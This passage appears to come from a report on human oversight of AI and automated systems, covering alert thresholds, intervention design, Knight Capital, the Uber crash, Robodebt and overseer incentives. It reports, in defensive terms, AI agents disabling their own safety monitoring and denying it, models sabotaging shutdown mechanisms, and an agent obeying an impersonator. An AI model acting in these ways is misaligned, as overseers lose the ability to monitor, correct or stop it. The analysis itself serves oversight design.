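Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are real, or about one in 112. The detector is right about 99% of harmless actions, but there are 9,999 of those for every harmful one, so even a small error rate swamps the real alerts. If *b* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags, then:

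share of alerts that are real = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

A better catch rate would barely change this, because a detector that caught all 100 harmful actions would still raise 10,099 alerts. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would make about one alert in 12 real. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for the false alarm rate on the kind of work the buyer does, as well as the catch rate.

Reviewing 10,089 alerts a day at 3 minutes each takes 504 hours, but the 50 reviewers in the earlier example have only 300 hours a day between them. They will also suffer from *alarm fatigue*, which means people respond more slowly to alarms, or stop responding, after too many false ones. Anthropic's testers similarly became less attentive to approval prompts. A reviewer who dismissed all 10,089 alerts unread would be right 99.1% of the time. If an overseer would spend 20 minutes to avoid accepting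 one error, as assumed earlier, each alert justifies only about 11 seconds of review.

### Choosing a threshold

Most detectors give each action a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more harm. The table gives invented figures for one detector at four thresholds. The last column assumes the 50 reviewers take alerts in random order until their 300 hours run out.

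| Threshold | Harmful actions flagged | False alarm rate | Alerts a day | Hours to review them all | Real alerts reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 5% | 50,093 | 2,505 | 12 |
| Medium | 90 | 1% | 10,089 | 504 | 54 |
| High | 70 | 0.1% | 1,070 | 54 | 70 |
| Very high | 40 | 0.01% | 140 | 7 | 40 |

At the low threshold, the detector catches nearly everything, but reviewers see only 12 of the 98 real alerts. The high threshold is the best of the four for this team, even before accounting for fatigue. Reviewers could do better still by checking the highest-scoring alerts first, but they can't wait until evening to sort the day's alerts if the harm happens within minutes.

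A company with more reviewers has to decide how much review to pay for. Lowering the threshold from high to medium flags 20 more harmful actions and adds about 9,000 alerts, which is 22½ hours of review for each extra harmful action. Lowering it from medium to low takes 250 hours for each one. That much review might be justified if the harm is a death, but not if it is a misfiled document.

The company can also reduce the number of actions the detector has to check. In the OpenAI figures described earlier, about 93% of a coding agent's actions stayed inside a sandbox where they could do little harm. If the same were true here and all 100 harmful actions fell outside the sandbox, the detector would have only 72,000 actions to check. At its medium threshold, it would raise about 809 alerts, still including 90 real ones, and reviewers could check them all in 40 hours. Sandboxing the agent beforehand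 would thus improve the alerts more than any of the four thresholds would.

These calculations need measured error rates, and a deployer can't tell from a detector's alerts what it missed. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a monitor to detect cheating by AI models and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. It then ran the monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many the monitor missed. A deployer can do the same with past incidents, though these will include only the kinds of harm that somebody noticed.

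### Giving every measure an owner and an action

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering an automated safeguard or a human review. A figure on a dashboard triggers neither until someone has decided what happens when it reaches a certain value. Each measure therefore needs a threshold, a named owner, a deadline and an action that the organisation has agreed beforehand. The benefits office cuts off about 80 claimants each working day. Part of its list might look like the example below, which gives job titles where the real list would name people.

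| Measure | Threshold | Owner | Deadline | Agreed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cut-offs in a weekly sample of 100 | 7 or more | Quality manager | Two days | Check another 100 |
| The same sample | 10 or more | Head of benefits | Same day | Suspend automatic cut-offs and have caseworkers decide |
| Cut-offs in one day | More than 150 | Duty manager | Before the next payment run | Hold them all and look for a data fault |
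| Disputed cut-offs still waiting for review | Any within two days of the payment date | Team leader | Before the payment date | Pay the claimant and review afterwards |

If nobcan name an action that a measure should lead to, the measure can stay in the log but shouldn't be on the dashboard. The deadline for acting should depend on how fast the harm happens, not on how often managers meet. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations also specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its access, order it to repeat the work or contest a result before anyone relies on it.

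The weekly sample has two thresholds because the number of errors it finds varies by chance. If 5% of cut-offs are wrong, as in the original example, a sample of 100 will contain 10 or more errors in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the sample will reach that threshold in 55% of weeks, so the office has about a 91% chance of noticing within three weeks. A threshold of 7 would detect the doubling in 88% of weeks, but it would also produce about 12 false alarms a year. That many false alarms are tolerable if each one leads only to checking another 100 cases, but would be very disruptive if each one suspended the system.

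Agreeing on the action beforehand means the owner doesn't have to argue about what to do when an alert arrives, but the owner still has to see it. Staff at Knight Capital received email warnings before the firm's 2012 trading disaster, and nobody acted on them. For serious harms, the organisation should decide what the system does if the owner hasn't responded by the deadline. The safest default is usually to pause.

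A deployer should also find out whether an alert stops the agent. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, warns that an agent may have completed an action before monitoring identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has done. For some types of request, OpenAI can send the developer an alert but doesn't automatically stop the agent, and this monitoring doesn't cover one type at all. A deployer that hasn't checked which type it uses could easily assume that an alert means the agent has stopped. OpenAI advises developers to show the available details to the person responsible for the task, who should compare the agent's actions with the intended work. It also advises them to keep human approval for consequential actions.

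### Keeping monitoring out of the system's reach

Thresholds and owners are useless if the monitored system can change what the monitor receives. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring and that one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The reasoning that models write as they work is also becoming a less reliable guide to their behaviour. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

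The agent's account should therefore have no permission to change the monitor, its settings or its stored records, and any change to them should need approval from a person who isn't relying on the agent's description of the change. Where possible, the software the agent acts on should write the log, so that if an agent deletes a customer's file, the database records the deletion. The green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display would not meet this standard, since they repeated what the agent had written about its own work.

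Missing data should also trigger an alarm, because a monitor that has stopped receiving data may show the same zeros as one that has found nothing wrong. The benefits office should therefore add a rule to its list: if no data arrives for 15 minutes, the system pauses and the engineer on duty finds out why.

An agent's own account can still give an overseer a lead. If its written reasoning mentions doing something outside its task, the overseer has good reason to investigate. Reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence that nothing happened. Passi and Singh consider an agent's explanation a poor substitute for reliable records, because it can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. An overseer who finds the explanation reassuring should check it against a record that the agent couldn't have written or altered.

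## Building the means to limit, stop and reverse a system

An overseer who finds that an agent's account disagrees with an independent record needs a way to respond. Someone has to build it in advance, because it is too late to add a pause function once a system is misbehaving.

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, had two language models classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of them. In many of these, a stop was feasible but nobody had put one in place. For systems that only gave advice or produced content, the missing part was usually the legal authority to stop them. For systems that acted with little supervision, such as vehicles, robots and software agents, the technical means were missing in 30 of 35 cases. Those 35 cases are a small sample, and the database mostly collects things that went wrong, so it will contain few harms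 that somebody prevented. Still, the finding suggests that builders of agents can't assume they will have the technical means to stop them.

### Seven kinds of intervention

The main ways of intervening in a running system run roughly from mild to drastic.

| Intervention | What it does | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Override one output | Rejects or replaces a single result | A gap between the output and its effect, and a way to enter a different result |
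| Narrow permissions | Leaves the system running with fewer tools, data or users | Separate permissions for each tool and group, which the system can't change |
| Slow down | Reduces the number of actions per minute | A rate limit at the point where actions leave the system, and a queue for the rest |
| Pause | Halts new actions so that work can resume later | Saved work, and a rule about who or what ends the pause |
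| Hand over to a person | Transfers the task to somebody | An early warning, a person who is ready, and working manual controls |
| Roll back | Returns the system to an earlier state and reverses its effects | Saved earlier states, and a way to undo each kind of action |
| Shut down | Ends the system's operation | A switch for each place where the system runs, and another way to do the work |

An organisation that hasn't built a narrow intervention may have to use a broad one. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not fully restore access until 1 July.

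Rolling back needs the most preparation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) explains that the software must save checkpoints, or records of the agent's state. Going back to a checkpoint restores the agent but not the outside world, so every action that has taken effect also needs a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes supplying a compensating action with every tool whose effects are reversible. An automatic breaker, a program that halts an agent when it runs over budget or keeps trying to exceed its permissions, could then reverse the damage without waiting for a person. However, compensation is often incomplete. For example, a refund doesn't make up for the week a customer spent without the money.

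Shutting down an agent is hard because it runs in several places at once. Perez lists six: the model, the connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. If the provider stops the model, instructions it has already issued may still go through. If the deployer cuts off one tool, the program may try another. Different firms usually control these places, and a deployer may control only the connections to tools and perhaps the program's server. For most deployers, the practical way to stop an agent is therefore to revoke its passwords and access keys, which works whatever the model produces.

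Telling the model to stop is much less reliable. In experiments that Perez describes, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Those tests were contrived, and a benchmark of more realistic scenarios found resistance to shutdown in about 16% of cases. Agents can also obey too readily. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Software outside the agent should therefore check who sent a stop command and then enforce it.

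### The case against relying on an emergency stop

Many organisations build only the last of the seven. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people are then left with bad options, and either let the system carry on or find an unofficial way around it. They put off pressing the stop button because stopping everything may be costly and restarting may be slow.

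Herrmann's example is the emergency brake assistant in lorries. A car joining the motorway just ahead can trigger braking that the driver doesn't want, so some drivers switch the assistant off, and some of them forget to switch it back on. A better button would suspend the assistant for a set time and then signal that it was on again. Herrmann calls a system *intervenable* if it offers a well-designed set of temporary interventions like this one, and sorts such interventions into six levels by how much planning they demand. In a warehouse where AI orders the stock, the easiest intervention is to delay one order until a storm has passed. Harder ones include changing a rule for a single case, changing it to see what happens, and changing it for a whole class of future orders. The hardest is to intervene in several processes that affect one another.

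The interface should always show whether an intervention is in force and who is in control, and record the reason for each intervention. If staff keep making the same correction, the organisation should change the system.

This case rests on reasoning and everyday examples. Herrmann notes that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind, which makes the idea hard to test. The emphasis on automatic resumption also suits temporary circumstances much better than suspected faults. A self-parking car that pauses for a group of children can safely continue once they have passed. But the head-scan tool that misses small bleeds after a change of scanner settings will still miss them when the timer runs out, so a pause for a suspected fault should last until a named person ends it.

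The milder interventions also don't replace the emergency stop, because choosing among six levels takes time. Even a single button can go unused. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody pressed the button within about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove that the campaign worked, but they show that most of the delay can come from deciding to press the button, since the button itself acts at once.

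### The timing condition

An intervention prevents unacceptable harm only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act + time to take effect < time until the harm becomes unacceptable

The last term on the left is easy to forget. A car needs distance to brake, and an agent's queued payments may continue after somebody stops it. When harm builds up at a steady rate, the right-hand side is the harm the organisation can accept divided by that rate. If people can't act fast enough, the organisation can slow the system down until they can, or have software intervene for them.

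### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the firm failed at every step of the timing condition on 1 August 2012.

Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one of them, and no second person checked. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. Knight had also moved the code that stopped the function once an order was filled, and had never retested it. When orders carrying the signal reached the eighth server, it kept buying and selling after they had been filled.

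At 8:01 a.m., a system began emailing staff warnings about an error, with the old function's name in them. It sent 97 messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Anyone who understood the first message would have had 89 minutes to fix the fault before it lost the company any money.

Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. But their monitoring tool couldn't stop orders, didn't display the limits that applied and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians searched for the cause while the system went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which rolled those servers back to an unsafe version. Incoming orders still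 carried the signal, so those servers began running the old function too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. At that average rate, a $20 million loss limit that automatically blocked further orders would have tripped in about two minutes. To keep the loss to $20 million without an automatic limit, staff would have had to detect the problem, decide what to do and stop the orders in the same two minutes. If they needed 45 minutes, the loss would have stayed within $20 million only if the system had lost money about 23 times more slowly.

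A limit on positions would have worked even faster. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them, at an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. The account where these positions gathered already had a $2 million limit, which would have tripped in about one second if Knight had connected it to the software that sent orders. A position limit also doesn't depend on estimating losses while prices are moving, and some of Knight's loss may not have been visible in the first minutes.

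### Pre-trade limits and market-wide halts

US rules already required such a connection. The SEC's market access rule, which took effect in 2011, makes brokers block orders that would exceed credit or capital thresholds set in advance. They must also block orders whose price or size looks wrong, or that appear to duplicate others. These *pre-trade* limits apply before an order reaches the market. Brokers must review them every year, and their chief executives must certify them.

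Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied with the rule. Its reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the order-sending software malfunctioned. The firm knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had one for certain strategies. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

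A deployer can limit an AI agent in the same way, by capping the money it spends in an hour or the number of files it deletes, and having the payment system or the database enforce the cap. The cap should also count actions still in progress. Knight's position limits ignored outstanding orders, so they would have lagged behind a system sending thousands of orders a second.

Stock exchanges apply a similar idea to the whole market. In the United States, they normally stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, they end trading for the day. These halts protect against panic across the market, but they would not have helped Knight, whose errors affected 154 stocks and barely moved the index.

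The record of halts is mixed. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, an automatic five-second pause in the main S&P 500 futures contract came just before prices steadied and began to recover. In March 2020 the 7% halt tripped on four days and the 13% halt never did, although on three of those days the market closed below the level at which it had stopped. China introduced halts at falls of 5% and 7% in January 2016. Both tripped on the first day and again three days later, and regulators then suspended the scheme. Many observers thought that traders had rushed to sell before the next halt locked them in. We can't know how those days would have gone without the halts, so the cases don't show how much the halts helped or hurt. They do suggest that people change their behaviour when they see a limit coming, though this matters less for a limit inside one firm's software.

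*Illusion of Control*, a paper on generative AI in finance, uses Knight and the flash crash to argue that firms should replace most human intervention at trading speed with automatic breakers and pre-approved limits, leaving only ambiguous cases to people. Knight's 45 minutes support the case for automation, but China's experience shows that an automatic stop with a badly chosen threshold can do damage just as quickly.

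### A handover that came too late

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had a person in the driver's seat whose job was to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
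| 5.2 to 1.5 | The system keeps changing its classification, and loses track of her movement each time |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and holds back its braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take control, but the system gave her no signal that the delay had begun. If the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits, the design also ruled out hard braking to make the crash less severe, and Uber relied on the operator to intervene.

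Nobody can take over a car in 0.2 seconds. About 19 minutes earlier on the same drive, the system had warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. She might have been faster in an emergency, but even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact, when the system first recognised the danger, would probably have come too late.

The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The design therefore depended on her noticing the danger before the system did. A company that plans a handover should measure how long people take to respond to the alert, including people whose attention has wandered, and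 compare that with how much warning the system can give. If the warning is shorter than the response time, the system must do something safe by itself.

Volvo, which built the car, had fitted automatic emergency braking that might have prevented the crash, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. With no response from the driver, it avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available while its own software was driving.

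### Stopping without causing harm

Stopping some systems can be dangerous. Perez compares AI agents with chemical plants, where the running process keeps heat and pressure under control and an abrupt halt can cause the explosion it was meant to prevent. Operators have to shut down the plant in a fixed order. A stopped agent can leave behind scheduled tasks and half-finished transactions, and somebody has to close each of them. Cutting the power may also destroy logs that investigators would need.

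Stopping a system does more harm as people come to depend on it. Suppose the benefits office also uses AI to decide 400 new claims a day, and its ten caseworkers can decide a total of 120 a day by hand. If the office suspends the system, 280 claims a day go undecided, and after five days 1,400 people are waiting. If the office can later clear an extra 100 claims a day, it will need 14 working days to catch up. If the fault was wrongly refusing 20 claims a day, the suspension has delayed 14 times as many people as it protected. Suspending the system only for the affected type of claim would be much better, provided the office has built the means to do that.

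A fallback needs *staff* who can still do the work without the system. The office has ten caseworkers. Matching the system's output would take 34, and few offices will keep 24 spare ones. The office therefore has to decide beforehand which claims the ten will handle first, and whether the other claimants should get a provisional payment. Caseworkers also need *data* they can read while the system is off, including a current list of claims and of the decisions the system had started but not finished. And they need *procedures* that cover the order in which to stop things, whom to tell, and who may restart the system and on what evidence. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that none fully specified when a stopped system may resume.

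Staff should rehearse the procedures, although a rehearsal can itself cause harm. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Every rehearsal should end with a check that everything is back to normal.

Where an agent controls physical equipment, Perez also recommends a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use. If a connected oven overheats while a child is alone in the kitchen, a stop that requires a password won't help. Commands sent over a network still need a check on who sent them.

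### Actions that nobody can undo

Pausing or shutting down an agent doesn't recall an email it has sent or restore a file it has permanently deleted. An irreversible action can cause harm immediately, so only a limit set beforehand can meet the timing condition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends marking every class of action as reversible or not, which shows a deployer where it needs such limits.

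Some actions are irreversible only because the system carries them out at once. Email software can hold messages for ten minutes, a database can keep deleted files for a month, and a finance office can release payments at the end of the day. Each delay gives people time to intervene but slows the service. A delay helps only if somebody checks during it or a problem is likely to show up before it ends.

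If delay isn't practical, a cap can limit the damage. Suppose an agent starts paying ten false invoices a minute, each for £500. If staff take 15 minutes to stop it, the company loses £75,000. A cap of £10,000 an hour would halt the payments after two minutes, even if nobody had noticed them. The cap should apply to the company's bank account as a whole, because ten agents with separate caps of £10,000 could still lose £100,000 in an hour.

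A cap does not help when a single mistake, such as publishing patients' records or giving a fatal dose of a drug, is unacceptable. The deployer should then withhold the permission, or require a person to approve each action and keep the actions few enough for that person to consider every one.

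## Giving overseers authority, incentives and skill

A person who can refuse an action may still let it through. In the benefits office, the step that required people to have power and use it succeeded only half the time, and a working override only provides the power. Whether people use it depends on how their organisation treats those who do, and on whether they still know the work well enough to trust their own doubts.

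### Why people leave an override unused

A junior doctor may not want to contradict a tool that the head of department chose. A caseworker with a target for closed cases may need twenty minutes to justify overriding the system but only one click to accept its answer. Some people are too tired or rushed to challenge the system's answer, and others think it is the answer their employer wants.

Fear of blame can stop even someone who has the time and the rank. Suppose a caseworker thinks a cut-off has probability *p* of being wrong. Let *a* be the cost of approving a wrong cut-off and *b* the cost of overriding a right one. Overriding is the better choice when:

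*p* > *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

If wrongly stopping a benefit does ten times as much harm as wrongly paying it, the caseworker should override a decision to stop it whenever the probability *p* that the decision is wrong is above 1/11, or about 9%. But the consequences for the caseworker may be different, because they are personally responsible for a mistaken override but can say that a mistaken approval followed the system. If a mistaken override would be five times as unpleasant for them as a mistaken approval, they will override only when *p* is above 5/6, or about 83%. Between 9% and 83%, they will approve the decision even though they suspect a fault and have the power to correct it. Training them to notice more faults won't change this, but their manager could, by not punishing reasonable overrides and by asking people to account for bad approvals too.

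### The hiring and lending experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals reject advice they know may be discriminatory (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants did sums for five minutes, which stood in for a job, and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

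Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 460 to decide alone, 474 to see grades from a fair AI and 477 to see grades from a discriminatory one. The grades came with an explanation of how much each characteristic had counted. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicants they picked had performed well.

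They followed the two kinds of AI equally often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. If they would otherwise have split evenly between the two applicants, the advice determined only about one choice in ten.

The AI's advice still changed who got picked. People deciding alone favoured women. This preference disappeared among people advised by the fair AI, while those advised by the discriminatory AI were biased against women. People advised by the discriminatory AI also chose Italians less often. The fair AI did not remove German participants' bias against Italians, because they could override good advice as easily as bad.

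The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), adds that participants rated the two kinds of AI as equally fair, despite what the researchers had told them. It also describes interviews with 13 of the professionals, who generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. Most didn't know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, and participants wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

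The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the differences between the groups' choices are good evidence of the AI's effect. A warning, an explanation and the final say, even together, were not enough to keep discriminatory advice from affecting the outcome. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants were averse to the algorithm's advice, even though they followed both AIs "equally", so the experiment doesn't show that people defer blindly to machines.

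The experiment can't show what people would do if their employer rewarded fairness. Nobody appointed the participants as overseers or asked them to prevent discrimination, and their pay depended on picking strong performers. The discriminatory models were also more accurate in the researchers' tests (about 91% compared with 85%), so following them could raise participants' pay. Many real jobs have similar incentives. The experiment also didn't test loyalty, since no employer was involved. The evidence on loyalty comes from 13 volunteers, so it can show that the attitude exists but not how common it is. A better test would be to tell some participants that company policy is to reject advice based on gender, and see whether their choices change.

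### Who takes the blame

People in these jobs may be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system's failure may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although a misleading light in the control room had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

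The term does not cover everyone who takes the blame. The operator of the Uber test car had a badly designed job, but investigators found that an attentive person could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The difference between a crumple zone and ordinary negligence depends on what the person could have done with the warning, time and authority they had.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented case of staff having too little authority. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI to claim back supposed overpayments of benefits. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had reported. For example, a person might have no work for 26 weeks, truthfully report this while claiming benefits, and then earn A$26,000 in the other 26 weeks. Averaging gives them A$500 a week for the whole year, so they seem to have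 hidden earnings while on benefits and to owe money that they don't.

Before Robodebt, officials already compared tax and benefit records, and compliance officers checked the most suspicious files, about 20,000 a year. Robodebt largely dropped that check and left recipients to prove that they didn't owe the money. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people. According to The Canberra Times, the warnings went unheeded and Taylor retired in 2017. Another former compliance officer told the official inquiry that managers had a "total obsession" with performance targets and effectively told staff with concerns to shut up. Other staff sent the inquiry anonymous accounts because they feared repercussions (Johnson, 2023). Members of the appeals tribunal could cancel individual debts, but the averaging continued.

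The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made recommendations that address this gap between seeing a fault and being able to stop it. It called for "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff" on new programmes and a process for managers to review and answer staff feedback. It also recommended that senior executives spend time in frontline jobs and that senior officials be told about significant tribunal cases.

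Robodebt fits Elish's account of power better than her account of blame. *Calls for ‘blinkered’ robodebt officials to face music* (Wong, 2024) reports that the public service regulator found 97 breaches of its code of conduct by 12 current and former officials, and named two former department heads. Australia's anti-corruption commission lists the inquiry's corruption referrals (NACC, 2026), which concerned the process that led to cabinet approval, the handling of an ombudsman's investigation and doubts about whether the scheme was legal, all matters well above a compliance officer's level. The damage fell on recipients, who had to disprove their debts until the government ended the scheme. But it took a royal commission to establish who was responsible, and most failures of automated systems don't lead to one.

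### The people around the system

Taylor's problem was with managers more than with software. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that this is true of oversight in general, and that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among people at least as much as on how one person interacts with a machine. Banks draws on sociological research into fields as different as radiology and policing, where expertise develops through contact with others. On this view, an overseer's judgement depends on relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people the decisions affect.

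AI can weaken the first of these. A confident risk score gives a professional less reason to ask a colleague for a second opinion, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may make criticism from colleagues harder to accept. Banks also wants professionals to work with developers on choosing data and monitoring models, since someone who can only correct outputs can't stop the same fault from recurring.

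Banks's essay doesn't measure whether better relationships lead people to catch more errors. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) provide a little support in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. They asked small groups to check an AI's grading of student tests. Participants often went through the answers one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating, and they asked for contact with other overseers, among other things. But relationships can also make oversight worse. The bankers and recruiters who put their employer first were responding to a relationship, as were Robodebt staff who kept quiet. An organisation therefore needs to give overseers some relationships that their manager doesn't control, such as a direct line to the developer or regular meetings with people who have challenged a decision.

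### Paying people to think for themselves

Money is a simpler incentive, and it could change how reviewers weigh effort against benefit, the choice that Vasconcelos saw behind much over-reliance. In a model by Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, a rational reviewer accepts the AI's answer instead of working one out when:

P(AI right) ≥ P(reviewer right) − effort ÷ stakes

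"Stakes" here means how much better off the reviewer is after a right decision than after a wrong one. If the stakes are £1 and the effort of working out the answer costs the reviewer the equivalent of 10p, they will accept advice from an AI up to ten percentage points less accurate than they are, even if they know exactly how accurate it is. A bonus for each right answer they work out themselves removes this incentive if it equals the cost of the effort divided by their chance of being right, which is 12.5p for a reviewer who is right 80% of the time.

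To test the idea, the researchers gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned 6p for each right answer. A second earned 3p, plus 3p if they solved the image themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p if they solved the image themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer accepted without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
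| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people rely on the AI much less. With the flat bonus, some people also admitted cheating by choosing to "solve" an image and then entering the AI's answer to collect the money. The targeted bonus looks better, with a gain of about seven points where human judgement was most useful. Holstein and colleagues report the accuracy differences as statistically significant, but the effects are small for groups of 60 people and could easily be chance. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly, so they probably got slightly fewer answers right in total (about 15, compared with 16 without a bonus).

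An employer can pay overseers for correct decisions only if someone eventually learns which decisions were correct. That is feasible for loans that may default or scans followed by a diagnosis, but much harder for rejected job applicants. Most overseers are also on fixed salaries, so it is easier to remove incentives that work against accuracy, such as targets for the number of cases closed.

### How overseers lose the skill they need

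Authority and pay are little use to an overseer who can no longer tell when the system is wrong. The best-known clinical evidence comes from a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland, who had begun using AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. According to *Communications of the ACM*, when these doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in 28.4% of patients before they had got used to it and in 22.4% afterwards, a drop of about a fifth.

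The study compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. It also measured how well doctors found growths by themselves, not how well they caught an AI's mistakes. These skills are probably related, because a doctor who overlooks a growth can't notice that the AI has overlooked it too.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem is general and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away the practice operators need for the rare emergencies it leaves to them. When an AI agent takes over the work, its user gets fewer chances to weigh evidence and becomes worse at judging the agent. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if developers treat users' approvals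 as a sign of success when they train the next model, tired users will reward plans that are easy to skim, and the model may learn to produce more of them.

That loop is plausible, but they present it as a possibility and don't demonstrate it. Some of their other evidence is indirect, including a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI and developers' accounts of their own boredom. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent asks its user to authorise actions in a long plan already under way. This is a fair reply about workload, but it doesn't settle how much skill people lose or how fast. Their slogan is also too broad. Someone who decides each case before seeing the AI's answer is still practising, so the loss depends on how people review.

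### Keeping the skill, and what it costs

The obvious remedy is regular practice without the system. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares this to pilots, who must regularly fly without autopilot. If each of the benefits office's ten caseworkers spends one morning a fortnight deciding claims by hand, this takes 5% of their time, or half a post, but they can keep working when somebody suspends the system. In medicine, practising on live patients would do more harm, because some of them would miss out on help that finds more disease. Doctors could practise on recorded examinations instead.

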